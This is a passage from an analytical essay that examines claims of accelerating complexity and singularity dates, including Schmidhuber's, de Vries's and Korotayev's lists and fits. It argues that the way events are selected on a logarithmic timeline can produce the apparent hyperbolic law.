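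Potapov's forecast in *Technological Singularity* relies on counts of parts and on a theory that the cybernetician Valentin Turchin published in 1977. Turchin described evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions". In each transition, a new system arises that controls the systems below it. Organisms first control their position by moving. Senses then control movement, simple reflexes control the response to the senses, learned associations control reflexes, thought controls associations, and culture controls thought.

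Potapov combines this ladder with his two regularities, that complexity grows exponentially within a level and that the time between transitions keeps getting shorter. He adds that the growth rate rises geometrically from level to level. From this he predicts another transition, to a system whose complexity will double in less than half a year and overtake that of all existing systems within a few decades.

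Turchin's ladder of transitions describes reasonably well how nervous systems developed, but Potapov acknowledges that it has no timeline. He takes a timeline from Kurzweil's fifteen lists, which record events such as the first mammals and the invention of writing. These events are not Turchin's transitions, so their spacing can't show that the time between transitions shrinks.

The evidence for exponential growth within a level is good for transistors but weaker for neurons. The first commercial microprocessor, sold in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and a leading AI processor of 2024 had 208 billion, which is one doubling every two years. Potapov says that the number of neurons has also grown exponentially, but he gives no counts. A roundworm has 302 neurons and a human about 86 billion, but two points aren't enough to show that the growth was exponential. The growth rate also depends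 on which animal is chosen as the endpoint, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human.

Sharov and Gordon's doubling times offer a rough test of the claim that growth speeds up geometrically from level to level. Their five quantities do not match Turchin's levels exactly, but they include genes, brains, language and computers. In a geometric pattern, each would grow faster than the last by about the same factor. The factors are 120, 3,900, 40 and 13. Growth does get faster each time, if such different units can be compared at all, but the factors vary too much to calculate the next one from them. Dividing the 18-month doubling time of computers by the smallest factor would give a next doubling time of six weeks, while dividing it by the largest would give about three hours.

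Potapov does not derive his figure of half a year. It is a cautious upper bound, since it requires growth only three times faster than that of computers. He calls the prediction testable, but he does not specify the kind of system or the unit of complexity, and he says only that the transition will come "within a certain time range". A supporter could therefore probably always find something that doubles every six months.

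### When complexity slows down

All these curves lead up to the present on Earth, and the trend can reverse over a different period. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) applied the method he had used on Modis's and Panov's lists to the early universe. His phases run from the first instant after the Big Bang, through the formation of atomic nuclei and atoms, to the third generation of stars. Several transitions fall within the first second, while the last measured phase took 8.2 billion years. The event rate falls as 0.549 divided by the time since the Big Bang (R² = 0.999996), a mirror image of its rise on Earth.

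Korotayev concedes that this fit "seems too good" and explains why. Each phase lasts so much longer than everything before it that its length nearly equals the age of the universe when it ends. If a phase ends at age T, its length is about T and its midpoint about T/2, so the rate is close to 0.5 divided by the midpoint, whatever the dates are. The fitted constant, 0.549, is close to this value. A milder version of this effect also raises the R² of the fits for Earth, because no gap can be longer than the time left before the limit date.

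He then tried a stricter test, plotting the dates against event number, and got an R² of 0.97 and an average factor of about 40 million between consecutive events. But in his table the age of the universe grows by a factor of 10²⁰ between one pair of transitions and by only about 7 between another. The corresponding ratios in Panov's list are all between 1.5 and 5.5.

Korotayev's defence is that the slowdown reflects the cooling of the universe, which was extremely fast at first and allowed particles, then nuclei, then atoms to form. This is a good physical reason for a slowdown, and it doesn't depend on the fit. He also finds that the event rate is proportional to the square of the temperature, but this adds little. Physicists already knew that the temperature of the early universe was inversely proportional to the square root of time, so any rate that is inversely proportional to time will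 also be proportional to the square of the temperature.

The trend depends heavily on the choice of window. Modis's list also begins with the Big Bang, but its next event comes 5.5 billion years later, so the early universe looks like the slow start of a long acceleration. Korotayev puts about a dozen transitions into the same period and finds a steep slowdown. He considers the symmetry between the slowdown and the acceleration striking and thinks it needs explaining, since cooling drove the slowdown, while he attributes the acceleration to feedback, in which more complex systems change faster. Much of the symmetry comes from measuring both trends as one divided by the gap between events.

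### LePoire's nested S-curves

LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* builds the changes of unit into its model. It divides the history of life into three phases, according to whether genes, brains or writing carried the new information. The phases began about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago, so each is a thousand times shorter than the one before. Within each phase are six smaller steps, all S-curves inside a larger one. Each step is about 3.16 times shorter than the one before, so six steps give a factor of about 1,000.

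LePoire's table of transitions follows this pattern very closely, with dates of 500, 150, 50, 15 and 5 million years ago and so on down to 50 years ago. He rounded the dates to suit the scheme. For example, he puts mammals at 150 million years ago, while Modis's list puts them at 210 million. LePoire presents the table as a possible way to organize history, and it can't serve as a test of the model.

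For the overall curve he combines hyperbolic and logistic growth:

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

Here y is complexity as a fraction of its final ceiling, and k is a constant. When y is small, the equation is close to the hyperbolic law, dy/dt = ky². Growth is fastest at y = ½ and then slows, so there is no limit date. LePoire suggests that if the inflection point came around 2000, the twenty-first century might see about as much change as the twentieth, and later change would slow in a mirror image of the past.

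LePoire supports nesting with a study of fundamental physics, in which he found S-curves for individual subfields inside a larger one for the whole field. He estimated that string theory would be half complete in 2030 and a further, still unknown stage in 2180. He says nobody knows why a large transition should split into six or seven smaller ones.

The model avoids an infinite result, but its ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. When complexity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the equation still gives 81 per cent of the growth that a pure hyperbola would.

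## How choosing events can produce the pattern

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published an even simpler scheme than LePoire's, in which each gap between events is half as long as the one before, and then asked whether the pattern came from history or from how people remember it. If it comes from memory, people listing key events in any century would find the same shrinking gaps, and their lists would always point to a date close to their own time.

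### Schmidhuber's list

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, written in 2006, Schmidhuber measures time in 80-year lifetimes, counting back from a limit date of 2040, which he calls the Omega point. The dates in the table follow from his formula. The last two entries were forecasts, and their descriptions come from a slightly later version of the list, in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007).

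| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread out from Africa |
| 256 | 18,000 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilizations |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Book printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
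| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Many computers exceed the raw computing power of a brain |
| 1/8 | 2030 | Machines that keep improving themselves (he puts this as a question) |

Schmidhuber gives each date a margin of not much more than 10 per cent. If he means 10 per cent of the time between the date and 2040, several entries need a wider margin. The entry at 1400 includes the Mongol Empire, which was at its largest around 1279, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. The first is 19 per cent too early for the entry and the second is 18 per cent too late. The Web, which he dates to 1990, is 25 per cent away from the date of its entry. Archaeologists have also found what appear to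 be stone arrowheads in South Africa from about 60,000 years ago, three times as long ago as the list's date for the bow and arrow.

Even a strict margin of 10 per cent would be easy to meet. On a logarithmic timeline, where each halving of the time left takes up the same length, the permitted windows cover 29 per cent of the line, so an event picked at random has about that chance of landing in one. There are hundreds of historical events to pick from.

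Schmidhuber had started with a shorter list, limited to computing. It runs from the first mechanical calculator (1623) to Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer (1834–1840), Kurt Gödel's theory and the first working program-controlled machines (1931–1941), and the Web (1990). The gaps are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century, so the next revolution was due by 2015 and the series should converge between 2030 and 2040. The two lists converge at nearly the same date, but the Web appears at 1990 on the shorter list and at about 2000 on the other, so the next revolution falls in 2015 or 2020 depending on the list.

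### The historian of 1525

Schmidhuber asked readers to take his list "with a grain of salt". He would be 77 in 2040, and he admitted that he very much wanted to see the Omega point. He thought this wish might lead him to notice patterns that suited it and to overlook others.

Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors commended him for this in a comment printed with Schmidhuber's (2012) update of the paper, but complained that he had "tendentiously picked" advances that matched the kind of AI he worked on. They chose Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, as the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium and were unimpressed by his neural networks for reading handwriting. Neural networks have since mattered far more than Watson, so Schmidhuber's choice now looks better than theirs. The episode shows that experts can badly misjudge recent events, which largely determine a list's limit date.

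Schmidhuber also objected that the fifteen lists Kurzweil had used to defend his chart were all by contemporaries, who probably shared a bias. He imagined historians in 1525. By his dating, printing had come to the West around 1444, Europeans had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had followed 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates of such events would converge on 1540.

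The example is hypothetical, and Schmidhuber says only that some historians of the time may have felt inclined to reason this way. The gaps also don't quite halve. With 1450 for Gutenberg's press and 1517 for the Reformation, they are 42 and 25 years, and the limit moves to about 1554. In his joke about Benjamin Franklin, Kelly blamed only the axes of the chart. Schmidhuber also pointed out that people in 1525 would have added other recent events that seemed important then but that hardly anyone remembers today. Later historians drop those events, so the crowding around 1525 disappears.

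He suggested that this may reflect a general rule by which individuals and societies give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that double in length the further back they go. The period from 160 to 320 years ago would get as much space as the period from 320 to 640 years ago, and only a few important events from each would be remembered. Such a rule would especially affect his own method because he took his events from "the major chapters in history books". If authors devote about one chapter to each doubling, the gaps between the events in those chapters will halve toward the present, whatever happened in the past.

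Experiments on memory support part of this. American presidents have taken office at a fairly steady pace, so any crowding in the names people recall must come from how people remember. The psychologists Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto compared three generations of students and found that each remembered its own recent presidents best, while recall dropped quickly for earlier ones. However, the students also remembered George Washington, his first successors and Abraham Lincoln, which shows that people also remember beginnings and a few great crises.

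### A proof from a logarithmic timeline

In January 2006, Pierre de Vries published a short proof that selection alone can produce the pattern. In his post on the blog deepfreeze9, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, he assumes that the person choosing the events has two reasonable aims, to cover a very long period and to include some recent events so that readers can relate to the list.

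The usual way to do both is to draw a logarithmic timeline that ends today, with equally spaced marks at 10, 100, 1,000 years ago and so on, and then spread the events evenly along it.

1. Let t be the number of years between an event and today, and number the events from the most recent backwards. Even spacing means that log t(i+1) − log t(i) is the same for every i.
2. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. So t(i+1)/t(i) is also constant. Call it r.
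3. Subtracting 1 gives (t(i+1) − t(i))/t(i) = r − 1. The gap between two neighbouring events is therefore always proportional to the time before the present.

For example, events 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago have gaps of 90, 900 and 9,000 years between them, and each gap is nine-tenths of the time from its older event to today. These dates again form Panov's series, with r as the shrinkage factor and today as the limit date.

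De Vries thought people choose events this way because they lose interest in things as they recede into the past. Someone in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the previous century as people now list for the twentieth. A modern list-maker reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, flight, nuclear weapons, the transistor and the Internet separately. De Vries called this the Special Present fallacy.

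He tested the proportionality on Modis's milestones using ordinary axes and got an R² of 0.7, which he found surprisingly good for such rough data. But on these axes, the few events from billions of years ago determine the fit, so the R² is little help in judging the human part of the list.

The proof shows that selecting events evenly on a logarithmic timeline is enough to create the pattern, but not that anyone selected them that way. A real process that accelerated geometrically towards the present would also leave events evenly spaced on that timeline. The shape of the curve therefore cannot confirm De Vries's judgement that selection is more plausible than "a mysterious cumulative complexity effect".

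The same argument applies to a timeline that starts at the Big Bang. Korotayev found that transitions in the early universe slow down as steadily as later ones on Earth speed up. Cosmologists usually count time logarithmically from the Big Bang, and anyone who spreads transitions evenly along that scale will get gaps that grow in proportion to the age of the universe. This could explain why so many events fall in the first second, whereas human memory hardly could.

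### What random events would look like

De Vries assumed perfectly even spacing, which no real list has. The following calculation, which comes from none of these authors, places events at random along a logarithmic timeline and measures how straight the resulting chart would be. This is a null model, meaning it shows what the data would look like if the supposed law did not exist.

Suppose a list of events runs from about 10 billion years ago to 20 years ago. That range spans twenty factors of e (2.718), and the list has on average one event per factor.

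1. Take an event t years before the end of the timeline. The next event comes when a fraction u of that time is left. With random placement at this density, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
2. The gap is (1 − u) × t. Taking natural logarithms, log gap = log t + log(1 − u).
3. On a log-log plot of gap against time left, the term log t forms a straight line and the term log(1 − u) scatters the points around it. The scatter has a variance of 1.
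4. The values of log t spread evenly over 20 units, which gives them a variance of 20²/12, or 33.3.
5. So R² = 33.3/(33.3 + 1) = 0.97.

A single list of twenty random events will usually have an R² between 0.93 and 0.99. Evenly spaced events all have the same u, so there is no scatter and R² is 1, or almost 1 if the dates are rounded.

The fit is so good partly because, as in Korotayev's fits for Earth, no gap can be longer than the time left, so no point can lie above the chart's diagonal. In the random model, only one point in ten falls below the diagonal by a factor of at least ten, because that requires the next event to arrive within the first tenth of the time left.

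The other reason is the enormous range of dates. Even with the same randomness and density of events, R² depends on how far back the list goes.

| List runs from 20 years ago back to | Factors of e | R² for random events |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 years ago | 5 | 0.68 |
| 440,000 years ago | 10 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion years ago | 20 | 0.97 |

The first row would have only about five events, so R² would vary widely between individual lists. Even so, someone could raise the expected R² from 0.68 to 0.97 by adding events from the fossil record and the history of galaxies to a list of human events, without improving the human part.

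A high R² with a slope near 1 shows that the listed events get closer together towards the end of the list. If key events had come once every 200 million years throughout the history of life, the gaps would stay the same while the time left shrank, and the chart would show a flat line. The fit can't show whether key events really became more frequent or the list-maker included more of the recent ones.

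A log-log chart also makes large errors look small. In the random model, when R² is 0.97, the gaps between events typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of about 2.7. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) calls a log-log chart "extraordinarily forgiving" because doubling or halving a value barely moves the point. On an axis that spans a factor of e²⁰ (about 500 million), doubling a gap moves its point by about 3.5 per cent of the chart's height.

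Panov's shrinkage factor of 2.67 corresponds to about one event per factor of e, so his list can be compared directly with a random list of that density. The time left at one of his revolutions, divided by the time left at the next, ranges from 1.8 to 5.3. In a random list with the same number of gaps, eighteen, about eight of these ratios would fall below 1.8 and about three would exceed 5.3. His events are therefore much more evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale than random ones.

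This counts against pure chance, but it leaves two explanations. Evolution may really follow such a regular pattern. Or Panov, like most people who divide the past into periods, may have merged events that seemed too close together and looked for others to fill the long gaps. Both habits make a list more even, and Modis openly merged events.

### Events that nobody would leave out

Few people would leave the origin of life, complex cells, agriculture, writing or the industrial revolution off a list of key events, so including them is not a matter of taste. But a list with only these five does not follow the law.

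| Event | Years ago | Time left ÷ time left at next event |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 |
| Complex cells | 2 billion | 200,000 |
| Agriculture | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| Writing | 5,200 | 21 |
| Industrial revolution | 250 | – |

The gaps get shorter overall, from two billion years to about five thousand. However, the first two gaps are almost equal, and so are the next two, so the ratios are too irregular to calculate a limit date. The regular pattern depends on the entries between complex cells and agriculture, such as reptiles, mammals, apes and stone tools, which are more open to dispute.

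Most of the events on the list are there because they lead to humans. In criticizing Kurzweil's chart, the biologist PZ Myers argued that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions. The first mammals lived more than 200 million years ago, the first even-toed hoofed animals about 55 million, the cattle family perhaps 20 million, and domestic cattle about 10,000. The gaps between these dates also shrink toward the present. Biologists know more about the recent part of any lineage, from which more rocks and fossils survive, and they divide it more finely.

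### Recent change may really be denser

Selection need not explain the whole pattern, because there are good reasons to expect more important inventions in recent centuries. De Vries suggested one, population growth, in *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), which he posted eleven days before his proof. He plotted the rate of Modis's milestones over the past two thousand years alongside world population. The two lines had the same slope, within the errors of what he called "very squishy data", and the rate was roughly two milestones per century for every billion people.

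De Vries's explanation is that more people have more ideas, which is close to the first step of Kremer's theory of population growth. It also predicts that breakthroughs will slow when population growth does. Kurzweil's theory of self-reinforcing complexity does not predict this.

By the dates in Modis's later table, the figure is closer to one milestone per century per billion people and stays fairly steady, between about 0.7 and 1.2 from the Renaissance to the Internet. But the ratio would be steady even if population had no effect on the rate of milestones. Korotayev's rounded event rate is 2 divided by the years left before the limit date, and the rounded population formula is 215 billion divided by nearly the same number of years. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.93 events per century per billion people at every date. Anyone who selects events spaced evenly on a logarithmic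 timeline ending near the present will get about the same ratio.

The ratio also depends on the list. Dvorkin's *Innovation Getting Slower?* quotes a report on the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who counted a different set of innovations and found that the rate of innovation peaked a century ago. De Vries's idea is still reasonable, and Kremer's comparison of regions that were cut off from one another gives it some support without relying on a list of milestones. But the idea covers only human history. The size of the human population cannot explain why the gaps shrink between bacteria and the first apes, which is partly why de Vries turned to selection.

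Korotayev has answered the suggestion that perception produces the pattern. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book containing his answer, Harper (2020) concludes that the book "clearly shows that the hyperbolic growth pattern is real". A close hyperbolic fit to a list of events could not establish this, because choosing events can produce the same hyperbola. The roughly hyperbolic growth of world population until the 1960s is better evidence, because it involves no choice of events.

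De Vries suspected that population was the main cause in historical times and that selection added to its effect. He had not tested this and doubted that the data were good enough to do so. A list could reveal such a mixture under some kinds of selection but not others. If list-makers are somewhat stricter about older events, a real acceleration would still show, because the gaps would shrink faster than selection alone would make them. If they fill a fixed number of places for each doubling of time before the present, as Schmidhuber's memory rule implies, the list would look the same whether real change had sped up a lot, a little or not at all.

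### Tests that could separate the two

The best test would use lists from earlier centuries, because the two explanations predict different limit dates for them. Selection produces a limit near the time of writing, so a list from 1700 should have many entries from the decades just before 1700. A real law would give the same limit whenever the list was written. If that limit is 2030 and each gap takes up half the remaining time, the gap that began in 1700 would last 165 years, and a well-informed historian writing then should have found only one or two key events since 1500.

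The test needs lists made by people who were trying to judge importance, and old chronologies often had other purposes. The English monk Bede, writing in 725, divided the past into six ages that began with the Creation, the Flood, Abraham, David, the Babylonian captivity and the birth of Christ. He calculated that the first five ages lasted 1,656, 292, 942, 473 and 589 years, and the sixth had already lasted more than seven centuries. The ages do not get steadily shorter, and their starting points do not cluster near Bede's own time. This is evidence against the idea that everyone always divides the past logarithmically, but Bede took his divisions from scripture and an older Christian tradition, so we can learn little from them about which events he would have chosen himself.

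Henry Adams's two limit dates from 1909 are closer to the modern lists. The first, 1921, was only twelve years away, which fits the selection explanation. The second, 2025, is close to the limits that Korotayev later fitted, which counts against it.

Another test is to fix the criterion of importance before looking at any dates. For example, a researcher could ask specialists to score several hundred events for their effects, without telling them why, and then keep every event above a score set in advance. The specialists would still know more about recent events, but they could not adjust their scores to make the dates fit a curve.

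In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used a stated criterion to identify eight major transitions in evolution, most of which either joined separate units into a larger whole or changed how living things pass on information. The first three belong to the origin of life and its genetic machinery, around 4 billion years ago. Complex cells came perhaps 2 billion years later, followed by sex, then by animals, plants and fungi, then by colonies such as those of ants, and finally by human societies with language. The gaps between transitions lengthen at first and shorten in the second half of the list. But the list has no entry for agriculture, printing or computers, so nobody could use it to calculate a limit date in this century.

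## Whether agreement between lists is evidence

If selection alone can make one list fit a hyperbola, a second list by a different author might show whether the pattern reflects more than one person's taste. Korotayev made the best case for this kind of evidence in his 2018 article. He at first had "serious doubts" about the work of Panov and Modis, and many complaints about how they had described, selected and dated their events. He changed his mind after he fitted the same formula to both lists and got almost the same result from each.

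### Korotayev's comparison

Korotayev assigned each gap's event rate to the date at which the gap began and fitted the formula

event rate = C/x^β

where x is the number of years left before the limit date, and the constant C and the exponent β are free. He chose the limit date by least squares. The results were

- Modis: 2.054/x^1.003, limit date 2029, R² = 0.9989
- Panov: 1.886/x^1.01, limit date 2027, R² = 0.9991

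He had expected some resemblance but, as he put it in capitals, not that the equations would be "SO SIMILAR".

The two authors had worked separately. Modis lived in Geneva and published in 2002, while Panov presented his results in Moscow the next year and read Modis's article only in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Korotayev also compared their bibliographies. Modis relied on about a dozen sources, all in English. Panov's Russian article cites thirty works, of which eighteen are by Russian scientists, nine are translations into Russian and three are in English. No source appears in both. (Panov's later English version added four articles from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev took his dates from the Russian one.)

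The lists also differ. Korotayev used 27 of Modis's milestones, starting with the Milky Way, and 20 of Panov's revolutions. Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both lists. Modis has ten events between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and Panov has seven. Flowering plants and the first orangutan appear only in Modis's list, and standardized stone tools only in Panov's.

Finally, Korotayev considered world population. Von Foerster's equation for its growth has an exponent of 0.99 and a limit date late in 2026, which Korotayev rounds to 2027. He concluded that "sufficiently rigorous global macroevolutionary regularities" have governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years. He reasoned that a shared bias might produce two similar lists, but that when two dissimilar lists and population data all give the same formula, they look more like measurements of a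 single process.

That inference is reasonable if the exponent, the constant and the limit date could each easily have come out differently. Some of them could have done so much more easily than others.

### Why the exponent is close to 1

Korotayev was more impressed by the exponents than by the dates. But De Vries's even spacing along a logarithmic timeline already produces an exponent of 1.

If the exponent were 1.1, each gap in Panov's list would tend to take up a smaller fraction of the time left before the limit than the one before it. His gaps begin between four billion and 77 years before the limit, so that fraction would have to shrink about sixfold from the first gap to the last. If early gaps took up 90 per cent of the time left, recent ones would take up 15 per cent. The list would then need about one event for each tenfold drop in the time left near the origin of life, and about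 fourteen in modern times. Someone who wants to cover the whole of history would be unlikely to draw up such an uneven list.

A list can also give an exponent near 1 without perfectly even spacing. In the random model of the previous section, a list of twenty events would give an exponent within about 0.04 of 1 roughly two times in three. Modis's and Panov's lists give exponents even closer to 1 because their events are more evenly spaced than random events, as the ratios in Panov's list showed.

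Korotayev got an exponent of 0.998 for the early universe from very unevenly spaced dates. Most of the early boundaries are round powers of ten, such as 10⁻⁴³, 10⁻³⁶ and 10⁻³² seconds, so neither the exponent nor the near-perfect R² of that fit can be evidence of a precise law.

The two exponents therefore show that Modis and Panov both spread their events fairly evenly over logarithmic time. This similarity is real, but it doesn't establish whether the events were already spaced that way or the spacing came from how Modis and Panov chose them.

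### Why the constants are similar

The constant C depends on how finely an author divides the past. For an ideal series it equals α/(α − 1), where α is the shrinkage factor, so it can't fall below 1. Panov's list has an average factor of about 2.65 if the limit is 2027, which makes C about 1.6. If he had kept every second event, C would be about 1.2, and with twice as many events it would be about 2.6.

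This formula understates differences between lists. Over the range each list covers, Modis's has about 30 per cent more events per unit of logarithmic time than Panov's, yet the published constants, 2.054 and 1.886, differ by only 9 per cent.

The two constants are also close partly because of the exponents. In these fits, a slightly larger exponent goes with a larger constant. Korotayev rounds Panov's exponent from 1.01 to 1 but keeps the constant at 1.886, which raises the predicted event rate at four billion years by 25 per cent. Fixing the exponent at 1 from the start gives best-fitting constants of about 1.97 for Modis and 1.67 for Panov, which doubles the difference between them to 18 per cent.

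The values also depend on where in each gap the rate is placed. Korotayev reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin in which C is closer to 1 than to 2 if each rate is assigned to the middle of its gap instead of the beginning. This choice doesn't change the historical events, so the number 2 has no special meaning.

The constants do show that Modis and Panov chose lists of similar length. Each wanted a few dozen events at most, enough to include mammals and printing but not every new order of insects or every improvement to the steam engine. If twenty to thirty events are evenly spaced over this stretch of time, the constant will be roughly 1.7 to 2.2.

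### What sets the limit date

Under the simple hyperbola, the time left at the start of a gap is C times the length of the gap, so each gap on a list implies its own limit date. The table shows the dates implied by the last three gaps on each list, using Korotayev's constants.

| List | Gap | Length (years) | Implied limit date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 1775–1900 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modis | 1900–1950 | 50 | 2003 |
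| Modis | 1950–1995 | 45 | 2042 |
| Panov | 1500–1835 | 335 | 2132 |
| Panov | 1835–1950 | 115 | 2052 |
| Panov | 1950–1991 | 41 | 2027 |

The last gap in Panov's list is enough to give the fitted date: 1950 + 1.886 × 41 ≈ 2027. The exact match is partly luck, since using the constant of 1.67 instead of 1.886 would give 2018. Within each list, the dates implied by different gaps differ by decades, so the two lists' agreement to within two years is far closer than the data can justify.

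Modis and Panov both put a key event in 1950 and another in the 1990s. They describe these events differently (the second is the Internet for Modis and mainly the collapse of the Communist bloc for Panov), but the formula uses only the dates, which give final gaps of 45 and 41 years. The two lists are most alike in these last dates, which determine the limit date.

The older events hardly constrain the date of the limit. Repeating Korotayev's regression on Panov's list gives 1.90/x^1.01 for a limit of 2027, very close to his published result. One can then fix the limit at other dates to see how much worse the fit becomes.

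| Limit date | Constant C | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.9989 |
| 2027 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 0.9990 |
| 2050 | 2.11 | 1.02 | 0.9990 |
| 2100 | 2.52 | 1.03 | 0.9985 |

All four charts look like the same nearly perfect line. By the usual 5 per cent test, the scatter of the points doesn't rule out either 2004 or 2050 as the limit date. The constant also shifts with the limit date, so two lists that share a limit date will tend to have closer constants. Korotayev counts the agreement on dates and the agreement on constants as separate coincidences, but they partly overlap.

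The table includes 2004 because Panov obtained that date himself. According to Korotayev, Panov used the same twenty events, including the one in 1991. Panov plotted the time left before the singularity against the number of each event, while Korotayev plotted the event rate against the time left. Changing the method moved the date by 23 years, compared with two years for changing the list.

The two lists can agree and still be wrong. Suppose each author had included AI and dated it to 2023, as Modis later did. Panov's last gap would run from 1991 to 2023 and imply a limit of 1991 + 1.886 × 32 ≈ 2051. Modis's would run from 1995 to 2023 and imply 1995 + 2.054 × 28 ≈ 2053. The lists would again agree to within two years, but on a date about 24 years later. (Refitting the whole of Panov's list gives a somewhat earlier limit, around 2046.) Lists that end with the same recent events will continue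 to agree as those events change, so their agreement can't show that any particular date is right.

### Adding world population

The population curve's exponent is better evidence than the lists' exponents, because it could have been quite different and came from data that didn't require anyone to choose events.

However, the comparison is between an event rate and a number of people. Korotayev explains in an appendix that if each key event adds one unit of complexity, the event rate is the speed at which complexity grows. The equivalent for population is the number of people added each year, which under von Foerster's law is proportional to the square of 1/(t* − t). The two growth rates therefore have exponents of 1 and 2, and the exponents match only when the growth rate of complexity is compared with the size of the population.

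Korotayev defends this choice with another result from Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. The gaps between the revolutions shrink by a similar factor, about 2.67. If population multiplies by a fixed factor from each revolution to the next, the event rate should be proportional to population, and both should follow the same curve. To explain the link, Korotayev offers a mechanism much like Kremer's.

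The mechanism is plausible for agriculture or industry, but the matching factors do not support it, because they follow from the hyperbola. Between the start of the Middle Ages, which Korotayev dates to 515, and the start of modern times in 1500, the time left before 2027 falls from 1,512 years to 527, a factor of 2.87. The rounded population formula gives 142 million people at the first date and 408 million at the second, an increase by the same factor. Any other two dates, such as those of the invention of chess and the first performance of an opera, would match just as well, at least as far as real population followed the formula.

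The population data also cover little of the period in question. Von Foerster's estimates start in the year 1, so they overlap with only the last five of Panov's twenty entries. Kremer's go back a million years, but human population data cannot confirm a pattern of timing that supposedly began with bacteria.

Korotayev himself cautions in a footnote that he "would not take too seriously such astonishingly similar values" for the limit dates, and that they involve a very high degree of coincidence. Another footnote shows how easily a match can turn up. Korotayev and his colleagues had earlier fitted a limit of 2005 to world economic output, as the political scientist Rein Taagepera had done in 1976, and he points out that this is very close to Panov's 2004. If the fit to Panov's list had stayed at 2004, it would have matched the limit for economic output, but it moved to 2027 and matched the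 one for population instead.

### Separate sources and a shared outlook

Two lists can share a view of the past even if their bibliographies have no title in common. Panov's entries follow the standard divisions that scientists and historians use in both Moscow and Geneva. His first revolutions mark the start of the Palaeozoic, the Mesozoic, the Cenozoic, the Neogene and the Quaternary. Later ones follow the archaeologists' periods, from the Lower Palaeolithic to the Neolithic, and then the ancient world, the Middle Ages and modern times.

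Geological eras already get shorter towards the present before anyone fits a curve to them. The Palaeozoic lasted nearly 290 million years and the Mesozoic 186 million, while the Cenozoic has so far lasted 66 million. Geologists put the boundaries where the fossils change, so the divisions aren't arbitrary, but they also partly reflect the better record of recent times. Readers who had never heard of each other would learn the same divisions from a Russian textbook and an American one.

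The two men were also both trained in physics, wrote in the first years of this century, and wanted a short list that led from the remote past to their own society. Both lists would therefore be expected to continue to about the time they were written. Using independent sources prevents the two lists from copying a date or an error from the same book, but it doesn't remove the effect of a shared outlook. To guard against that, a researcher would need lists by people who lived at other times or who were not tracing a path to modern humanity.

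Korotayev rightly treats the differences between Modis's and Panov's lists as evidence of independence, but they also create a difficulty for the law. If life on Earth passed through a definite series of revolutions, two careful observers should mostly find the same ones. Modis and Panov found different events with the same spacing. Korotayev could reply that a law of rates doesn't need identical events, just as two earthquake catalogues with different thresholds can reveal the same change in the frequency of earthquakes. But that works only if Modis and Panov each applied a consistent threshold over the whole period, which is in dispute.

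The agreement does rule out some explanations. Panov got even spacing without Modis's widening time bins, so binning can't be the whole cause. The pattern also can't be peculiar to either man or a result of carelessly copied dates. Educated people of the early 2000s who set out to list the main steps from the first cells to their own time seem to space them evenly on a logarithmic scale. Asking a few hundred more of them could confirm this, but showing that the world itself changed at that pace would take a different kind of evidence.

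### From turning point to forecast of AI

In 2018 Korotayev interpreted the limit date as a sign of an inflection point after which change would slow, and he did not expect an explosion of technology. His main reason was that world population had stopped growing hyperbolically about half a century before the calculated limit. He thought change in general had also begun to slow some decades before 2027. He repeated this interpretation when he republished the analysis in 2025.

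Also in 2025, Korotayev used the date to support a forecast of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a highly qualified specialist. The forecast appears in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, an article he wrote with Askar Akaev and Ilya Ilyin, two colleagues at Moscow State University, for the Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The article puts the probability of such AI by 2027–2029 "close to one" because these years "surprisingly coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity".

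The article still expects the pace of evolution to fall after 2027–2029 and rejects the unprecedented acceleration that Kurzweil forecast. It argues that the mechanism of evolution will change at that point, because humans will no longer be the only intelligent agents on the planet. Over the next 15 to 20 years, people can either form a partnership with AI and continue to progress, or let it displace them and decline. This period ends when machines surpass humanity as a whole around 2045, a date the article takes from Kurzweil.

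These views are compatible, but together they weaken the argument from the coincidence. Akaev and colleagues hold that the process reached its top speed and began to slow in the second half of the twentieth century. If so, it left the hyperbola decades ago, and the date when the old curve would have become infinite no longer marks anything in particular. For example, the limit date of the population curve passed in November 2026 without any change in the course of population. The article gives no reason why a limit date should still have some deeper meaning after the process has left the curve.

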